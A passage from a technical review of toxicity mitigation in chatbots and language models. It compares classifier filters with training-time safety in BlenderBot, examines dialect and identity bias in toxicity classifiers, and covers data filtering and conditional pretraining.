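Xu and colleagues picked a weight of 1.5 for the tests with human judges. A higher weight reduced the flagged replies with almost no downside in friendly chat, which made 1.5 the obvious choice by those two measures. However, as the middle column shows, the model had to change the subject in two out of three Reddit discussions to bring the flagged share down from 10.0% to 0.9%.

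### The same classifier, in training or in use

The most informative experiment in the paper uses the same classifier both in a two-stage system around BlenderBot and to alter BlenderBot's fine-tuning data. Xu and colleagues ran it with two of their classifiers, one trained only on human labels and the other on both human and machine-generated labels.

The test set had 180 dialogues from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue that were not in the training data. It included 30 attacks on each of six chatbots, among them the original BlenderBot, both baked-in models and both two-stage systems, so it did not reflect only one model's weaknesses. Each system wrote the next reply in every dialogue, and three people judged it. According to Xu and colleagues' project page for the data, the judges assessed only this last reply, so each score is a share of 180 replies. If they found a reply unacceptable, they also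 guessed how much of the population would object.

| BlenderBot with | Acceptable (%) | Most people would object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No safety measure | 55.0 | 12.2 |
| Human-label classifier, in training only | 75.6 | 7.8 |
| Human-label classifier, in use | 87.2 | 3.3 |
| Classifier with added machine labels, in training only | 78.3 | 9.4 |
| Classifier with added machine labels, in use | 83.9 | 3.3 |
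| Replacement in pretraining as well as fine-tuning | 68.3 | 11.1 |
| Adversarially trained classifier, in use | 94.4 | 0.6 |

Baked-in training raised the acceptable share by 20.6 points with one classifier and 23.3 with the other, far more than chance would produce with 180 dialogues. These gains were about two-thirds and four-fifths, respectively, of the improvement from using the same classifier at deployment.

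The differences between using a classifier at deployment and using it only in training are smaller and less certain. With the human-label classifier, the two-stage system gave 157 acceptable replies and the baked-in model gave 136, a gap of 11.6 percentage points. Treating the two sets of replies as independent samples gives a standard error of about 4.1 points and a 95% range of roughly 4 to 20 points, so the gap is probably real. With the other classifier, the counts were 151 and 141, a gap of 5.6 points with about the same standard error. The 95% range is about −3 to 14 points, so on this evidence the two could be equally safe.

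These ranges are probably a little too wide. Both systems answered the same 180 dialogues, so comparing them dialogue by dialogue would remove the variation in how hard the dialogues are, but that requires the individual judgements, and the published results give only totals. The sampling error also doesn't account for any disagreement about what counts as acceptable.

Xu and colleagues also recorded how often each chatbot said something offensive during the live adversarial conversations they collected. This second source of evidence contains far more replies than the first.

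| BlenderBot with | Replies recorded | Offensive (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No safety measure | 5,841 | 29.4 |
| Human-label classifier, in training only | 7,182 | 19.3 |
| Human-label classifier, in use | 5,268 | 9.9 |
| Classifier with added machine labels, in training only | 7,143 | 24.2 |
| Classifier with added machine labels, in use | 5,372 | 10.9 |

Here both baked-in models produced about twice as many offensive replies as the two-stage systems with the same classifiers, and the gap was larger for the classifier whose advantage was uncertain in the fixed test. Xu and colleagues warn against using these figures to evaluate the models, because the workers became more skilled during the collection and did not attack every chatbot at the same time. Differences in skill could explain some of the gap, but only a large difference, in the same direction for both classifiers, could explain all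 of it. Together with the fixed test, the figures make it likely that both classifiers protect better at deployment than in training.

The right-hand column of the judges' table supports the same conclusion. Baked-in training removed many of the replies that only a few people would mind, but it reduced the share of replies that most people would object to only from 12.2% to 7.8% or 9.4%. The two-stage systems reduced that share to 3.3%. The counts are small (3.3% is six replies), so it would be unwise to rely on these figures alone.

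The 94.4% in the last row belongs to a two-stage system whose classifier was trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. Its 16-point lead over the best baked-in result, 78.3%, does not isolate the effect of running a classifier in use, because Xu and colleagues did not train a baked-in model with the adversarially trained classifier. This system also had an easier test than the others, since its classifier had trained on dialogues from the same collection as the 180 test dialogues, and none of those 180 came from an attack on it.

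### Why the trained-in version lags

Xu and colleagues did not explain the gap and left closing it to future work. The training rule is one likely cause. The classifier flags an example if either the message or the target response is offensive, but in use, the model has to decide whether to change the subject before a response exists. If a Reddit user asked a harmless question and received an abusive answer, replacement turns the exchange into an example of changing the subject after a harmless question. Nothing in the question distinguishes it from thousands of others with ordinary answers, so the model cannot learn from it when to change the subject.

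A two-stage system doesn't have this difficulty because its classifier reads the reply after the chatbot has written it. This matters for attacks that rely on innocent-looking questions. When a worker asked whether it had a least favourite country, BlenderBot said that it lived in the U.S. and hated it there. Only the answer is offensive. (The adversarially trained classifier let this one through as well, so reading the reply is no guarantee.)

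Facebook's next chatbot used a version of baked-in safety that avoids the problem, though that may not have been why it was chosen. According to ParlAI's *BlenderBot 2.0*, the project page for the 2021 release, its developers trained the model to add a warning marker to the end of any unsafe response. The software around the model can then detect the marker and send a safe reply instead. The model classifies its own response after writing it, as a separate classifier would, but without a second network. However, anyone who runs the model can ignore the marker as easily as they could remove a filter, so this method loses one of the main reasons for training safety into the model.

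BlenderBot 2.0 did much better than the original in automated tests on four sets of conversations. On the adversarial set, 5.0% of its replies were flagged by at least one detection tool, compared with 23.3% for the original of the same size. The newer chatbot also had a long-term memory, internet search and different training data, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the marker. ParlAI still advised users to add a safety layer. Facebook researcher Kurt Shuster told Engadget, in *Facebook’s BlenderBot chat AI no longer has the mental capacity of a goldfish*, that the company used both baked-in and two-stage techniques.

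### What sets off a non-sequitur

Xu and colleagues also trained a full-size model with non-sequiturs in both its pretraining and its fine-tuning. If more exposure to the safe response made a model safer, this one should have been the safest. It was on Reddit discussions, where the classifier flagged 0.1% of its replies. But human judges found only 68.3% of its replies to the adversarial dialogues acceptable, the lowest score of the three baked-in models. The fine-tuned model scored 75.6%, a difference small enough to be chance. The gap between the model's nearly flawless result on one test and its failure almost a third of the time on the other does need explaining.

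The model responded with non-sequiturs 97.2% of the time on Reddit, so it almost never said anything offensive there. In friendly chats between crowd-workers, the rate was 0.4%. The model had therefore learned to separate the two kinds of conversation extremely well, but these rates don't show whether it did so by detecting offence or by some easier method.

The polite conversations in the fine-tuning data came from crowd-workers, while the altered examples probably came mostly from Reddit, where the classifier had flagged so much text. A model could therefore do well more easily by learning to change the subject whenever text read like Reddit, whatever it was about. The adversarial dialogues are chats between a crowd-worker and a bot, and many of the attacks contain no rude words. A model that relied on style would treat them like the polite conversations, in which it had learned to answer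 normally.

The fine-tuned model's 66.1% fits this account. The removal experiment deleted 30% of the Reddit examples, which suggests that the classifier would flag the last message in at most 30% of discussions. If so, more than half of the model's non-sequiturs on Reddit came after messages that the classifier would not have flagged. This inference from the published totals could be tested by giving the model Reddit discussions that people had judged harmless and counting how often it changed the subject.

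The peer-reviewed version, *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021), reports a non-sequitur rate of 95.8% for the model that had 66.1% in the 2020 version. The human judgements are identical in both. Perhaps the team repeated the automatic test with a different setting or a retrained model. The higher figure strengthens the case that the model was responding to style.

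That version also includes a new test with human judges, on 180 comments from the Wikipedia Toxic Comments collection. The judges found 67.8% of the original BlenderBot's replies acceptable, compared with 97.8% to 98.3% for the two-stage systems and 99.4% to 100% for the baked-in models. Xu and colleagues concluded that baked-in training performs best when nobody is deliberately trying to provoke a bad reply. Its lead over the two-stage systems is only a handful of replies, so it would be fairer to call the result a tie, though that is still impressive for a model running without a separate classifier.

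The result doesn't show that the model recognised the abuse. Comments by Wikipedia editors also differ from friendly chat, and the model may have responded to that difference instead. A model that changed the subject after every comment would score 100%. To show that the model can identify abuse, the test would also need harmless comments and a penalty for changing the subject unnecessarily.

The engagingness results have a similar limitation. Against the original BlenderBot, the two fine-tuned models with non-sequiturs won 46% and 49% of comparisons, and the one with non-sequiturs in pretraining won 45%. None of these differs significantly from an even split. But in the conversations that the workers compared, the three models changed the subject in only 0.0%, 0.5% and 0.0% of their replies, so the workers were judging almost entirely ordinary conversation. The results are good evidence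 that the training did no noticeable damage to the chatbot's small talk. The training also avoids a fault of the two-stage system with the human-label classifier, which interrupted 2.6% of the time. But the results don't show how people feel when they mention something painful and the chatbot changes the subject.

### Teaching the model when not to change the subject

In 2023, researchers at Meta (formerly Facebook) tried baked-in safety again and encountered the overuse problem. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* describes experiments on a 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3, using conversations between members of the public and the deployed chatbot. The researchers sorted the conversations into four levels, from friendly to very hostile.

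The researchers first used the 2020 recipe with a single stock reply, which said that the subject seemed sensitive and proposed another. A safety classifier then rated 99.4% of the model's replies in the most hostile conversations as safe, up from 59.8%. But a separate model, trained on people's ratings to predict whether a reply was good, rated only 39.7% of its replies as good, down from 90.4%. The researchers attribute this drop to the model giving the stock reply in safe conversations too, because the reply had appeared so often as a training target, with so little connection to the conversation around it.

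One fix was to vary the reply and include the subject of the user's message, so that the model could connect the refusal with a topic. The other was to add negative examples, in which a safe conversation was paired with the stock reply and training made that reply less likely.

| BlenderBot 3, 3 billion parameters | Replies predicted to be good (%) | Safe replies, most hostile conversations (%) |
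|---|---|---|
| Trained on rated replies, no baked-in safety | 90.4 | 59.8 |
| Training against unsafe replies only | 71.3 | 64.8 |
| One stock reply | 39.7 | 99.4 |
| Varied stock replies | 87.7 | 99.4 |
| Varied stock replies and negative examples | 90.4 | 99.6 |

With both repairs, the model matched the original on predicted quality and kept the gain in safety. In the experiment in the second row, the researchers trained the model to avoid replies that the classifier had flagged, without giving it replacements. The model often became incoherent. They suggest that it had learned what to avoid in a sensitive conversation but had too few examples of what to say instead.

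The negative examples are conversations of the same general kind, from the same users and the same chatbot, where changing the subject is wrong. Such examples were probably missing in 2020. Relying on the style of the text would give the wrong answer on them, so the model has to learn some other sign that a message is unsafe.

The 99.6% is much less reliable than it looks, because the classifier that counted the unsafe replies had also picked out the training examples. Xu and colleagues had warned in 2020 that a two-stage system looks perfect when its own classifier evaluates it, so they used human judges. The same objection applies to a model trained on the classifier's labels. An attack that the classifier misses would go into the training data without a safe reply and then also pass the test. The experiment shows convincingly that the overuse can be fixed. Its evidence that the model is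 safe is much weaker, because nobody reported human judgements of safety for these 3-billion-parameter models.

There is direct evidence of such blind spots in this product line. The classifier that came with BlenderBot 3 had an F1 of 80.5% on the 2020 adversarial dialogues but only 51.4% on conversations with the public. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because the classifier was already filtering the chatbot's replies, so the offensive ones that remained were those it had missed. Retraining on labelled conversations from the deployment raised the figure to 98.4%. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* adds that the researchers kept a safety classifier running on top of the model in deployment, to catch what training had not prevented.

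## What toxicity filtering removed besides toxicity, 2019 to 2021

The Facebook researchers mostly worried about offensive text that their classifiers missed. Other researchers studied the harmless text that classifiers flagged, a disproportionate amount of which was written by or about the groups that online abuse most often targets. Deleting this text before training would leave gaps in what a model learns.

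### Labels that tracked identity and dialect

Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw (2017) report in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* that their early toxicity classifiers gave unreasonably high scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". The training data consisted of 127,820 comments from Wikipedia talk pages, and the word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. About 9.6% of the test comments were toxic. If the training data had a similar share, around 58% of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic, and a classifier trained on few harmless uses of the word could reduce its errors by treating the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

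This could happen even if every rater labelled correctly, because people had used the word as an insult. With dialect, the raters' judgements contributed to the problem.

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examines two collections of tweets that researchers often used to train hate-speech classifiers. Sap and colleagues used an existing model, built from geolocated tweets and census data, to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in African American English. This dialect has its own grammar and vocabulary, and many African Americans use it, though not all of them and not all the time. The estimated likelihood had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in one collection and 0.35 with the label "abusive" in the other, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

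Classifiers trained on these labels reproduced the pattern. Among tweets that raters had not called offensive, the first collection's classifier flagged 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English, the variety associated with white Americans. Overall accuracy did not reveal this gap, because it was higher for African American English (94.3%) than for white-aligned English (87.5%). Given the 46.3% error rate and 94.3% accuracy, raters must have called at least seven in eight of the African American English tweets offensive, so a classifier that flagged all of them would be right at least that often.

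Those error rates are also accurate only if the raters' labels are correct, which is doubtful. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in African American English, a score of 95%. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found the same bias in all five.

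Sap and colleagues assumed that tweets in one dialect don't contain more abuse than tweets in another, and acknowledged that checking this would require a deep understanding of social norms. They also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on the assumption. Crowd-workers judged whether tweets could offend anyone, and for tweets in African American English, 42.5% of the answers were "yes". This fell to 33.1% when the instructions included the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1% when workers were asked to consider the author's likely race. Some workers may have been trying not to seem prejudiced, but the drop still suggests that many of the original labels depended on raters not knowing more about the speaker.

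*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) suggests that the way researchers choose which comments to label may also introduce bias. One of the two collections Sap and colleagues studied started from a list of 1,000 hate-speech terms. Searching for those terms would probably also return many tweets in which people use a reclaimed slur among friends.

### Measuring what a model writes

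In 2020, *RealToxicityPrompts* warned that filtering training data with Perspective could remove text by African American authors and make models worse at handling text by people who aren't white. Other researchers used the paper's test to study filtering.

The test has 100,000 prompts, each the first half of a sentence from a web page that Reddit users had linked to. The sentences come from four bands of Perspective score, 25,000 from each. A model continues each prompt 25 times, and Perspective scores every continuation. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of a prompt's 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more.

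Both metrics measure a model's worst output, so they can be high even when most continuations are harmless. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a toxicity probability of 0.88 after toxic prompts and 0.48 after harmless ones. If every toxic prompt had the same 8% chance of producing a toxic continuation, the probability of at least one in 25 continuations would be 1 − 0.92²⁵ ≈ 0.88.

The researchers then trained GPT-2 further on text that Perspective rated non-toxic, which lowered the two probabilities to 0.59 and 0.23. A control token for non-toxic text lowered them only to 0.84 and 0.44, consistent with the Facebook researchers' weak results with tokens on their larger chatbot.

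### Filtering a whole pretraining corpus

Before this extra training, GPT-2 had already learned from a collection in which 4.3% of documents scored 0.5 or more on Perspective, even though OpenAI had excluded some offensive Reddit forums. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) tested what happens when a model is never trained on the flagged text. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a collection of about 365 million web documents, after deleting every document that scored above a Perspective threshold of 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05.

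These thresholds are very low. Welbl and colleagues note that 0.7 to 0.9 is advisable for moderating comments. Only 0.6% of the documents in C4 scored 0.5 or more, yet the strictest filter deleted 78% of the collection. By Perspective's estimate, fewer than 1% of the deleted documents were more likely than not to be toxic. Welbl and colleagues add that low thresholds might bypass Jigsaw's bias reduction work, which focused on higher scores.

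They also tested a classifier in use. This separate BERT model checked up to four continuations and released the first that scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. The table gives the toxicity probability for each combination.

| Documents kept for training | Toxic prompts | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts, classifier in use | Harmless prompts, classifier in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
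| All | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Score up to 0.2 (85%) | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Score up to 0.1 (57%) | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Score up to 0.05 (22%) | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Filtering clearly worked by this measure, and even the mildest filter, which kept 85% of the documents, had a large effect. But putting a classifier around the unfiltered model worked better than the strictest training filter, scoring 0.31 against 0.41 after toxic prompts. The comparison favoured the training filter, because Perspective both selected its data and scored the results, while the classifier around the unfiltered model was a different model from Perspective. The Facebook experiments, which used a different training method and human judges, had similar results.

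The two measures also complemented each other. With the strictest filter and the classifier together, the probability after toxic prompts was 0.08.

### Why raters stopped agreeing with the scores

Welbl and colleagues doubted that differences between such low scores still meant anything, so they had people rate 300 continuations from each system. The 300 deliberately included extra ones with high Perspective scores, and at least three people from a pool of 49 rated each continuation. Agreement between raters for the unfiltered model was 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, close to the 0.45 that Wulczyn and colleagues found for Wikipedia comments. The instructions left raters unsure how to rate sarcasm, quoted insults and rudeness towards hateful groups such as Nazis.

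The human raters confirmed that the methods reduced toxicity, and systems with lower average Perspective scores mostly had lower average human toxicity ratings too. But after strong detoxification, the raters judged most continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless. For example, the system with the strictest filter and an active classifier wrote a description of a Belgian-style beer, which scored 0.90, and an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons, which scored 0.95.

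Much of this would happen with any imperfect classifier, because precision falls as toxic text becomes rarer. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of toxic continuations and 1% of harmless ones. If 8% of a model's continuations are toxic, 87% of the flags are correct. If training reduces the toxic share to 0.5%, only 29% are correct, even though the classifier's error rates have not changed.

False positives were more common for some subjects than for others. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all the unfiltered model's continuations, but in 4.1% of those that scored above 0.5. With the strictest filter, the share among high-scoring continuations was 30.2%. For "muslim", that share rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. The filtered model may not have used these words more often. As swearing and insults became rarer, words that Perspective wrongly treated as toxic made up more of what it still flagged. But some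 of the flags were right. One of the researchers checked 50 continuations and judged 32% to be false positives and 34% toxic, with the rest unclear.

A developer who kept tightening the filter to lower the toxicity score would therefore increasingly train the model to avoid harmless mentions of gay people and Muslims. Welbl and colleagues concluded that it was unclear whether lowering the score further would make the output less toxic to a human reader.

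The scores were also misleading about dialect. When the prompts were tweets, the strictly filtered model had a toxicity probability of 0.22 after African American English and 0.14 after white-aligned English. Human raters gave average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, respectively, with standard errors as large as the difference. The sample was small, at 100 continuations for each dialect and model, but it gives no sign that the model responded more offensively to African American English.

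### What the filtered models lost

Welbl and colleagues measured the damage by loss, the quantity that pretraining reduces. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so it also rises when a model predicts text badly. The strictly filtered model's overall loss was about the same as that of an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters, less than a third of its size. Strict filtering also lowered accuracy from 50.1% to 34.9% on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can use information from much earlier in a passage. But raters found short samples almost as grammatical, comprehensible and consistent as before filtering.

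The loss rose by 34% on the documents most likely to be toxic, as intended, and by 7% on those least likely to be toxic. An average over harmless text does not show differences between groups, so Welbl and colleagues tested some groups separately.

The evaluation used Wikipedia sentences about actors and about Americans of different ethnic backgrounds, and tweets in the two dialects. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about female and male actors equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, it was worse at the sentences about women. Among the ethnic groups, sentences about Hispanic Americans were the easiest for the unfiltered model to predict, but their loss increased the most after filtering. Filtering introduced differences that the original model didn't have.

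Filtering raised the model's loss more on African American English tweets than on white-aligned ones, widening an existing gap. The unfiltered model's loss was 5.53 on the African American English tweets and 4.77 on the white-aligned ones, so its perplexity was about twice as high on the former. C4 contained very little of the dialect to begin with, about 0.07% of documents. Perspective scored 27.9% of the African American English tweets above 0.5 for toxicity, compared with 15.4% of the white-aligned ones.

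Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), at Berkeley and the University of Washington, found similar effects with other methods. (Albert Xu, the lead author, is not the Xu of the Facebook experiments.) *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* tested four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. One was to fine-tune it on non-toxic comments, which requires no classifier at deployment. The other three steered or screened the model's output during generation.

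"Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices" (2021) mainly compared pairs of tweets that said the same thing in African American English and white-aligned English, so that differences in subject between the dialects would not affect the results. Fine-tuning and two steering methods all raised perplexity more on harmless African American English tweets than on harmless white-aligned ones. They also raised it more on tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim" than on the white-aligned tweets. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities.

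The other steering method had an adjustable strength. As the strength increased, so did the ratio of the model's perplexity on African American English to its perplexity on white-aligned English, from about three with no steering to almost 400 at high strength. No one would deploy a model steered that strongly, since its predictions had largely broken down.

Crowd-workers then compared continuations from the altered models with those from the original GPT-2. They found the altered models less toxic, but worse at staying on topic, writing fluently and matching the prompt's style when the prompt was in African American English. The biggest problem was staying on topic, where one steering method won only half as often after African American English prompts as after white-aligned ones. With 50 prompts in each dialect, this is modest evidence, but it suggests that the increases in perplexity reflected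 a difference users would notice. Xu, Pathak and colleagues worried that speakers of the dialect would have to switch to another variety of English to be understood.

A small increase in loss is poor evidence of safety, although a large increase is good evidence of harm. Welbl and colleagues showed this for a filter applied to a model's output. Suppose the model gives a document *x* of *n* tokens (words or pieces of words) the probability *p(x)*, and the filter accepts it with probability *c(x)*, which is always at least some small positive number ε. If the model tries again after each rejection, the system produces *x* with probability *p(x)c(x)/Z*, where *Z* is the overall acceptance rate. Since *Z* is at most 1, this probability is at least ε*p(x)*, so the filter can raise the loss per token by at most −ln(ε)/*n*.

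If ε is one in a hundred million and a document has 500 tokens, the filter can increase the loss by at most about 0.04. It could therefore block almost everything the model wrote about female actors and barely change the model's loss on such text. Welbl and colleagues advise similar caution with filters used in training, because a model that learned to imitate the filtered output perfectly would have the same bias and the same small increase in loss.

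### Which costs would follow from any filter

Both papers attribute the removals to biased classifiers, and the evidence for this is strong in the case of dialect. The paired tweets have the same meaning, and Sap and colleagues had shown that raters judged the same words differently once they knew the dialect. A filter without this bias would not delete a harmless document because of its grammar.

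The cause of the worse performance on text about particular groups is harder to identify. In the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues studied, a filter that made no mistakes would still delete about 58% of the comments containing "gay", compared with about 10% of all comments. A model trained on the remaining comments would see the word less than half as often, though in less hostile sentences. The increase in loss on sentences about women could have a similar cause, if web pages that mention women also attract more abuse.

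Low thresholds caused some of the damage. At a threshold of 0.05, even a filter with perfectly calibrated scores would delete documents with a 6% chance of being toxic, nearly all of which are harmless. If harmless text about a group scores even slightly higher on average than other text, a threshold this low can remove a large share of the harmless text about that group.

Having less data is a less likely explanation. Welbl and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps and saw no sign that the smaller datasets caused overfitting, where a model memorises its training text instead of learning general patterns. But they did not train a model on a random 22% of C4, which would have shown the effect of having less data on its own.

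Removing toxic text from the training data also makes a model slightly less useful for recognising toxicity, and even a perfect classifier could not avoid this. Welbl and colleagues built a small toxicity detector on top of each model's internal representations, and its F1 score dropped from 0.78 with the unfiltered model to 0.73 with the strictly filtered one.

### Better-balanced labels and other repairs

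Dixon and colleagues had already tried to repair the classifier by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles to its training data. The passages contained the over-flagged identity terms, and the researchers assumed they would rarely be toxic. They checked 1,000 passages and found that 99.5% were non-toxic. For each term, they added enough passages that comments containing it were toxic about as often as comments in the whole collection. They did this separately for comments of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short.

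They then tested the classifier on artificial sentences, such as "I am gay" and "I hate all gay people", substituting a long list of identity terms in turn. Their measure of how much the false-positive rate varied between terms fell by 29%, from 74.13 to 52.94. Adding the same number of random passages did not reduce it. On ordinary comments, the classifier was practically as good as before at ranking toxic comments above harmless ones. The repair therefore had no obvious drawback, but most of the variation remained.

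It would also be harder to apply to dialect. Wikipedia articles contain many harmless uses of "gay" but hardly any African American English, so people would have to find harmless examples elsewhere and check them. Telling raters about a tweet's dialect, as Sap and colleagues did, addresses the labels directly but requires a reliable guess at the dialect. Xu, Pathak and colleagues recommended better labels but warned that they can cost more, and that methods for training a fair classifier on biased labels were still far from perfect. Neither they nor Welbl and colleagues filtered a corpus with a repaired classifier, so it remained unknown how much of the damage that would prevent.

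Filtering out text in African American English makes a model worse at both reading and writing the dialect. Another defense of filtering is that a chatbot should not write in the dialect anyway. Welbl and colleagues argued that a language model has no identity and so should not use reclaimed slurs, even where members of a group can safely use them. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English. But those users still need the chatbot to understand them, so a developer who wants to change only how the model writes needs a method other than deleting text.

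### Whether later work measured the same costs

The 2021 experiments used models that are small and old by current standards, so their exact figures may not hold for newer ones. Later researchers have mostly measured what filters delete and have not trained models on the filtered data. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) says there is limited research on how toxicity filters affect models.

Deas and colleagues found that documents in African American English made up at most 0.18% of each of 12 pretraining collections. One of these, C4, was filtered with a block list that removes any page containing a listed obscene or offensive word. They found that the list deleted about 37% of the documents that a dialect classifier had identified as African American English, but only about 8% of all documents. The list removed many texts that native speakers of the dialect rated as stereotyped or inappropriate,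 but these raters still objected to about a quarter of the texts that remained.

A test of 16 newer filters, including ones for language and general quality as well as toxicity, found that 13 were more likely to keep mainstream English. This evidence is weaker than it appears. The test used documents that the dialect classifier rated at 80% or higher, but when people checked C4 documents with such ratings, they found features of the dialect in fewer than a third. Many of the documents were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which a quality filter ought to remove.

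*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined four pretraining filters on sentences from the web. Among sentences flagged by at least one filter, a list of sexual vocabulary accounted for 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people (people who are not transgender). A list of slurs accounted for a slightly larger share of the sentences mentioning cisgender people, because it contained no slurs against transgender people. Two students reviewed a sample and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged, but the sample deliberately included many cases on which the automated systems disagreed, so the figure probably overstates the error rate in ordinary use.

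Neither audit involved training a model, so neither measured the increases in loss that Welbl and colleagues found. O'Brien and colleagues, and Rathi and Radford, trained models on filtered data, but their filters removed technical knowledge, so their results provide little evidence about dialect or the people whom a toxicity filter tends to misjudge.

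## Grading text instead of deleting it, 2022 to 2025

A developer can also keep flagged text and train on it together with the classifier's label, so that the model learns to recognise toxic text without writing it in ordinary use. The control tokens of 2020 used this method, with weak results on large chatbots. Between 2022 and 2025, researchers made it work much better, mainly by labelling smaller pieces of text and changing what the model learns from the flagged pieces.

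### Sorting a model's own output

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, put tokens on text that the model itself had written. They began with a large version of GPT-2 and 85,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, and repeated three steps:

1. The model continues each prompt. Perspective scores the continuations, which go into a growing pool.
2. A program sorts the pool by score and divides it into five equal grades, each with its own token.
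3. The model trains to produce each continuation when given the prompt and the token for its grade. A penalty keeps its predictions close to those of the original GPT-2, so that it does not give up fluency for a better score.

After the first pool is built, the model writes new continuations with the top grade's token in front. These make the pool cleaner, so text that once earned the top grade can later drop to a lower one. After training, the operator always supplies the top grade's token, and no classifier runs.

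On harmless prompts, Quark lowered the toxicity probability from 0.520 to 0.035. The fixed token in *RealToxicityPrompts* had barely lowered it on a similar test. The output's perplexity, measured with a larger GPT-2 model, rose slightly, from 11.3 to 12.5. Quark may have done better because it repeatedly trained the model on its own least toxic outputs, whereas the fixed token labeled text written by people.

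Human judges saw a smaller improvement. They rated Quark's output less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons, more toxic in 7%, and equally toxic in the rest. When they compared Quark with a GPT-2 trained further on non-toxic text, they rated each model less toxic in 12% of comparisons, although Perspective gave that GPT-2 a toxicity probability of 0.360, ten times Quark's. The measures differ, since toxicity probability depends on the worst of 25 continuations. But Perspective had also supplied the grades for Quark's training, so Quark was tested with the same classifier it had been trained to score well on.

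### Good and bad sentences

Quark corrects a model already trained on ordinary web text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) instead used labels from the start of pretraining. Their models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens from the Pile, a public text collection. They split the documents into sentences and scored each one with Detoxify, a toxicity classifier trained on comments released by Jigsaw. They put a "good" token before each sentence that scored below a threshold and a "bad" token before every other sentence. They found that tagging individual sentences worked substantially better than tagging longer stretches of text.

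The threshold for a "bad" token was a toxicity probability of only 0.00056, so many of the sentences marked "bad" were presumably harmless. Mislabeling a sentence does less damage than wrongly filtering it out, because the model still learns grammar and facts from it. If the classifier flags a dialect too often, the model should still learn to read that dialect, though it will probably write it less often after a "good" token.

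Ordinary pretraining maximises the sum of log *p* over all the words in the text, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each word after reading the ones before it. Conditional training, Korbak and colleagues' name for the method with tokens, maximises

*L* = Σ [log *p*(*c* | earlier text) + log *p*(*s* | earlier text, *c*)]

over all sentences *s*, where *c* is the token in front of the sentence and the earlier text includes the earlier tokens.

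They compared it with unlikelihood training, which has no tokens and trains the model away from bad sentences:

*L* = Σ log *p*(*s* | earlier text), over good sentences, + α Σ log(1 − *p*(*w* | earlier text)), over every word *w* in bad sentences

The number α sets the strength of the penalty, and was 1 in the toxicity experiment. The table shows the calculation for the sentence "You are an idiot", which the classifier would mark as bad. It uses natural logarithms and invented probabilities, which are the same for both methods for simplicity.

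| Word | Model's probability | Conditional training, log *p* | Unlikelihood, log(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| You | 0.02 | −3.91 | −0.02 |
| are | 0.60 | −0.51 | −0.92 |
| an | 0.05 | −3.00 | −0.05 |
| idiot | 0.20 | −1.61 | −0.22 |
| Sum | | −9.03 | −1.21 |

Conditional training raises all four probabilities, so the model gets better at writing this insult, but mainly after a "bad" token. The formula also includes the probability of the token itself, so the model learns to predict whether the next sentence will be toxic. At deployment, the operator puts a "good" token at the start, and the software stops the model from producing either token.

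Unlikelihood training lowers all four probabilities. About three-quarters of the penalty, 0.92 out of 1.21, falls on "are", because the model gave it the highest probability. The word is harmless, and the model needs it in many other sentences.

Korbak and colleagues had each model write 4,096 passages without a prompt and averaged the toxicity scores Detoxify gave them. The average was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011, about a thirteenth as much, after conditional training. Filtering gave the second-lowest average. To filter, they deleted documents whose average score was too high and repeated the rest to keep the amount of training the same.

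The methods differed more in how they affected the models' general performance. On LAMBADA, which tests the use of information from earlier in a passage, conditional training was slightly more accurate than ordinary training. Filtering lowered accuracy, and unlikelihood training lowered it drastically, perhaps because it penalises common words. Conditional training also came closest to ordinary training after fine-tuning on a set of language-understanding tasks. In this experiment, labelling was safer than deletion and harmed performance less. Some of the advantage may come from the finer labels, though, since the filter was applied to whole documents and the tokens to single sentences.

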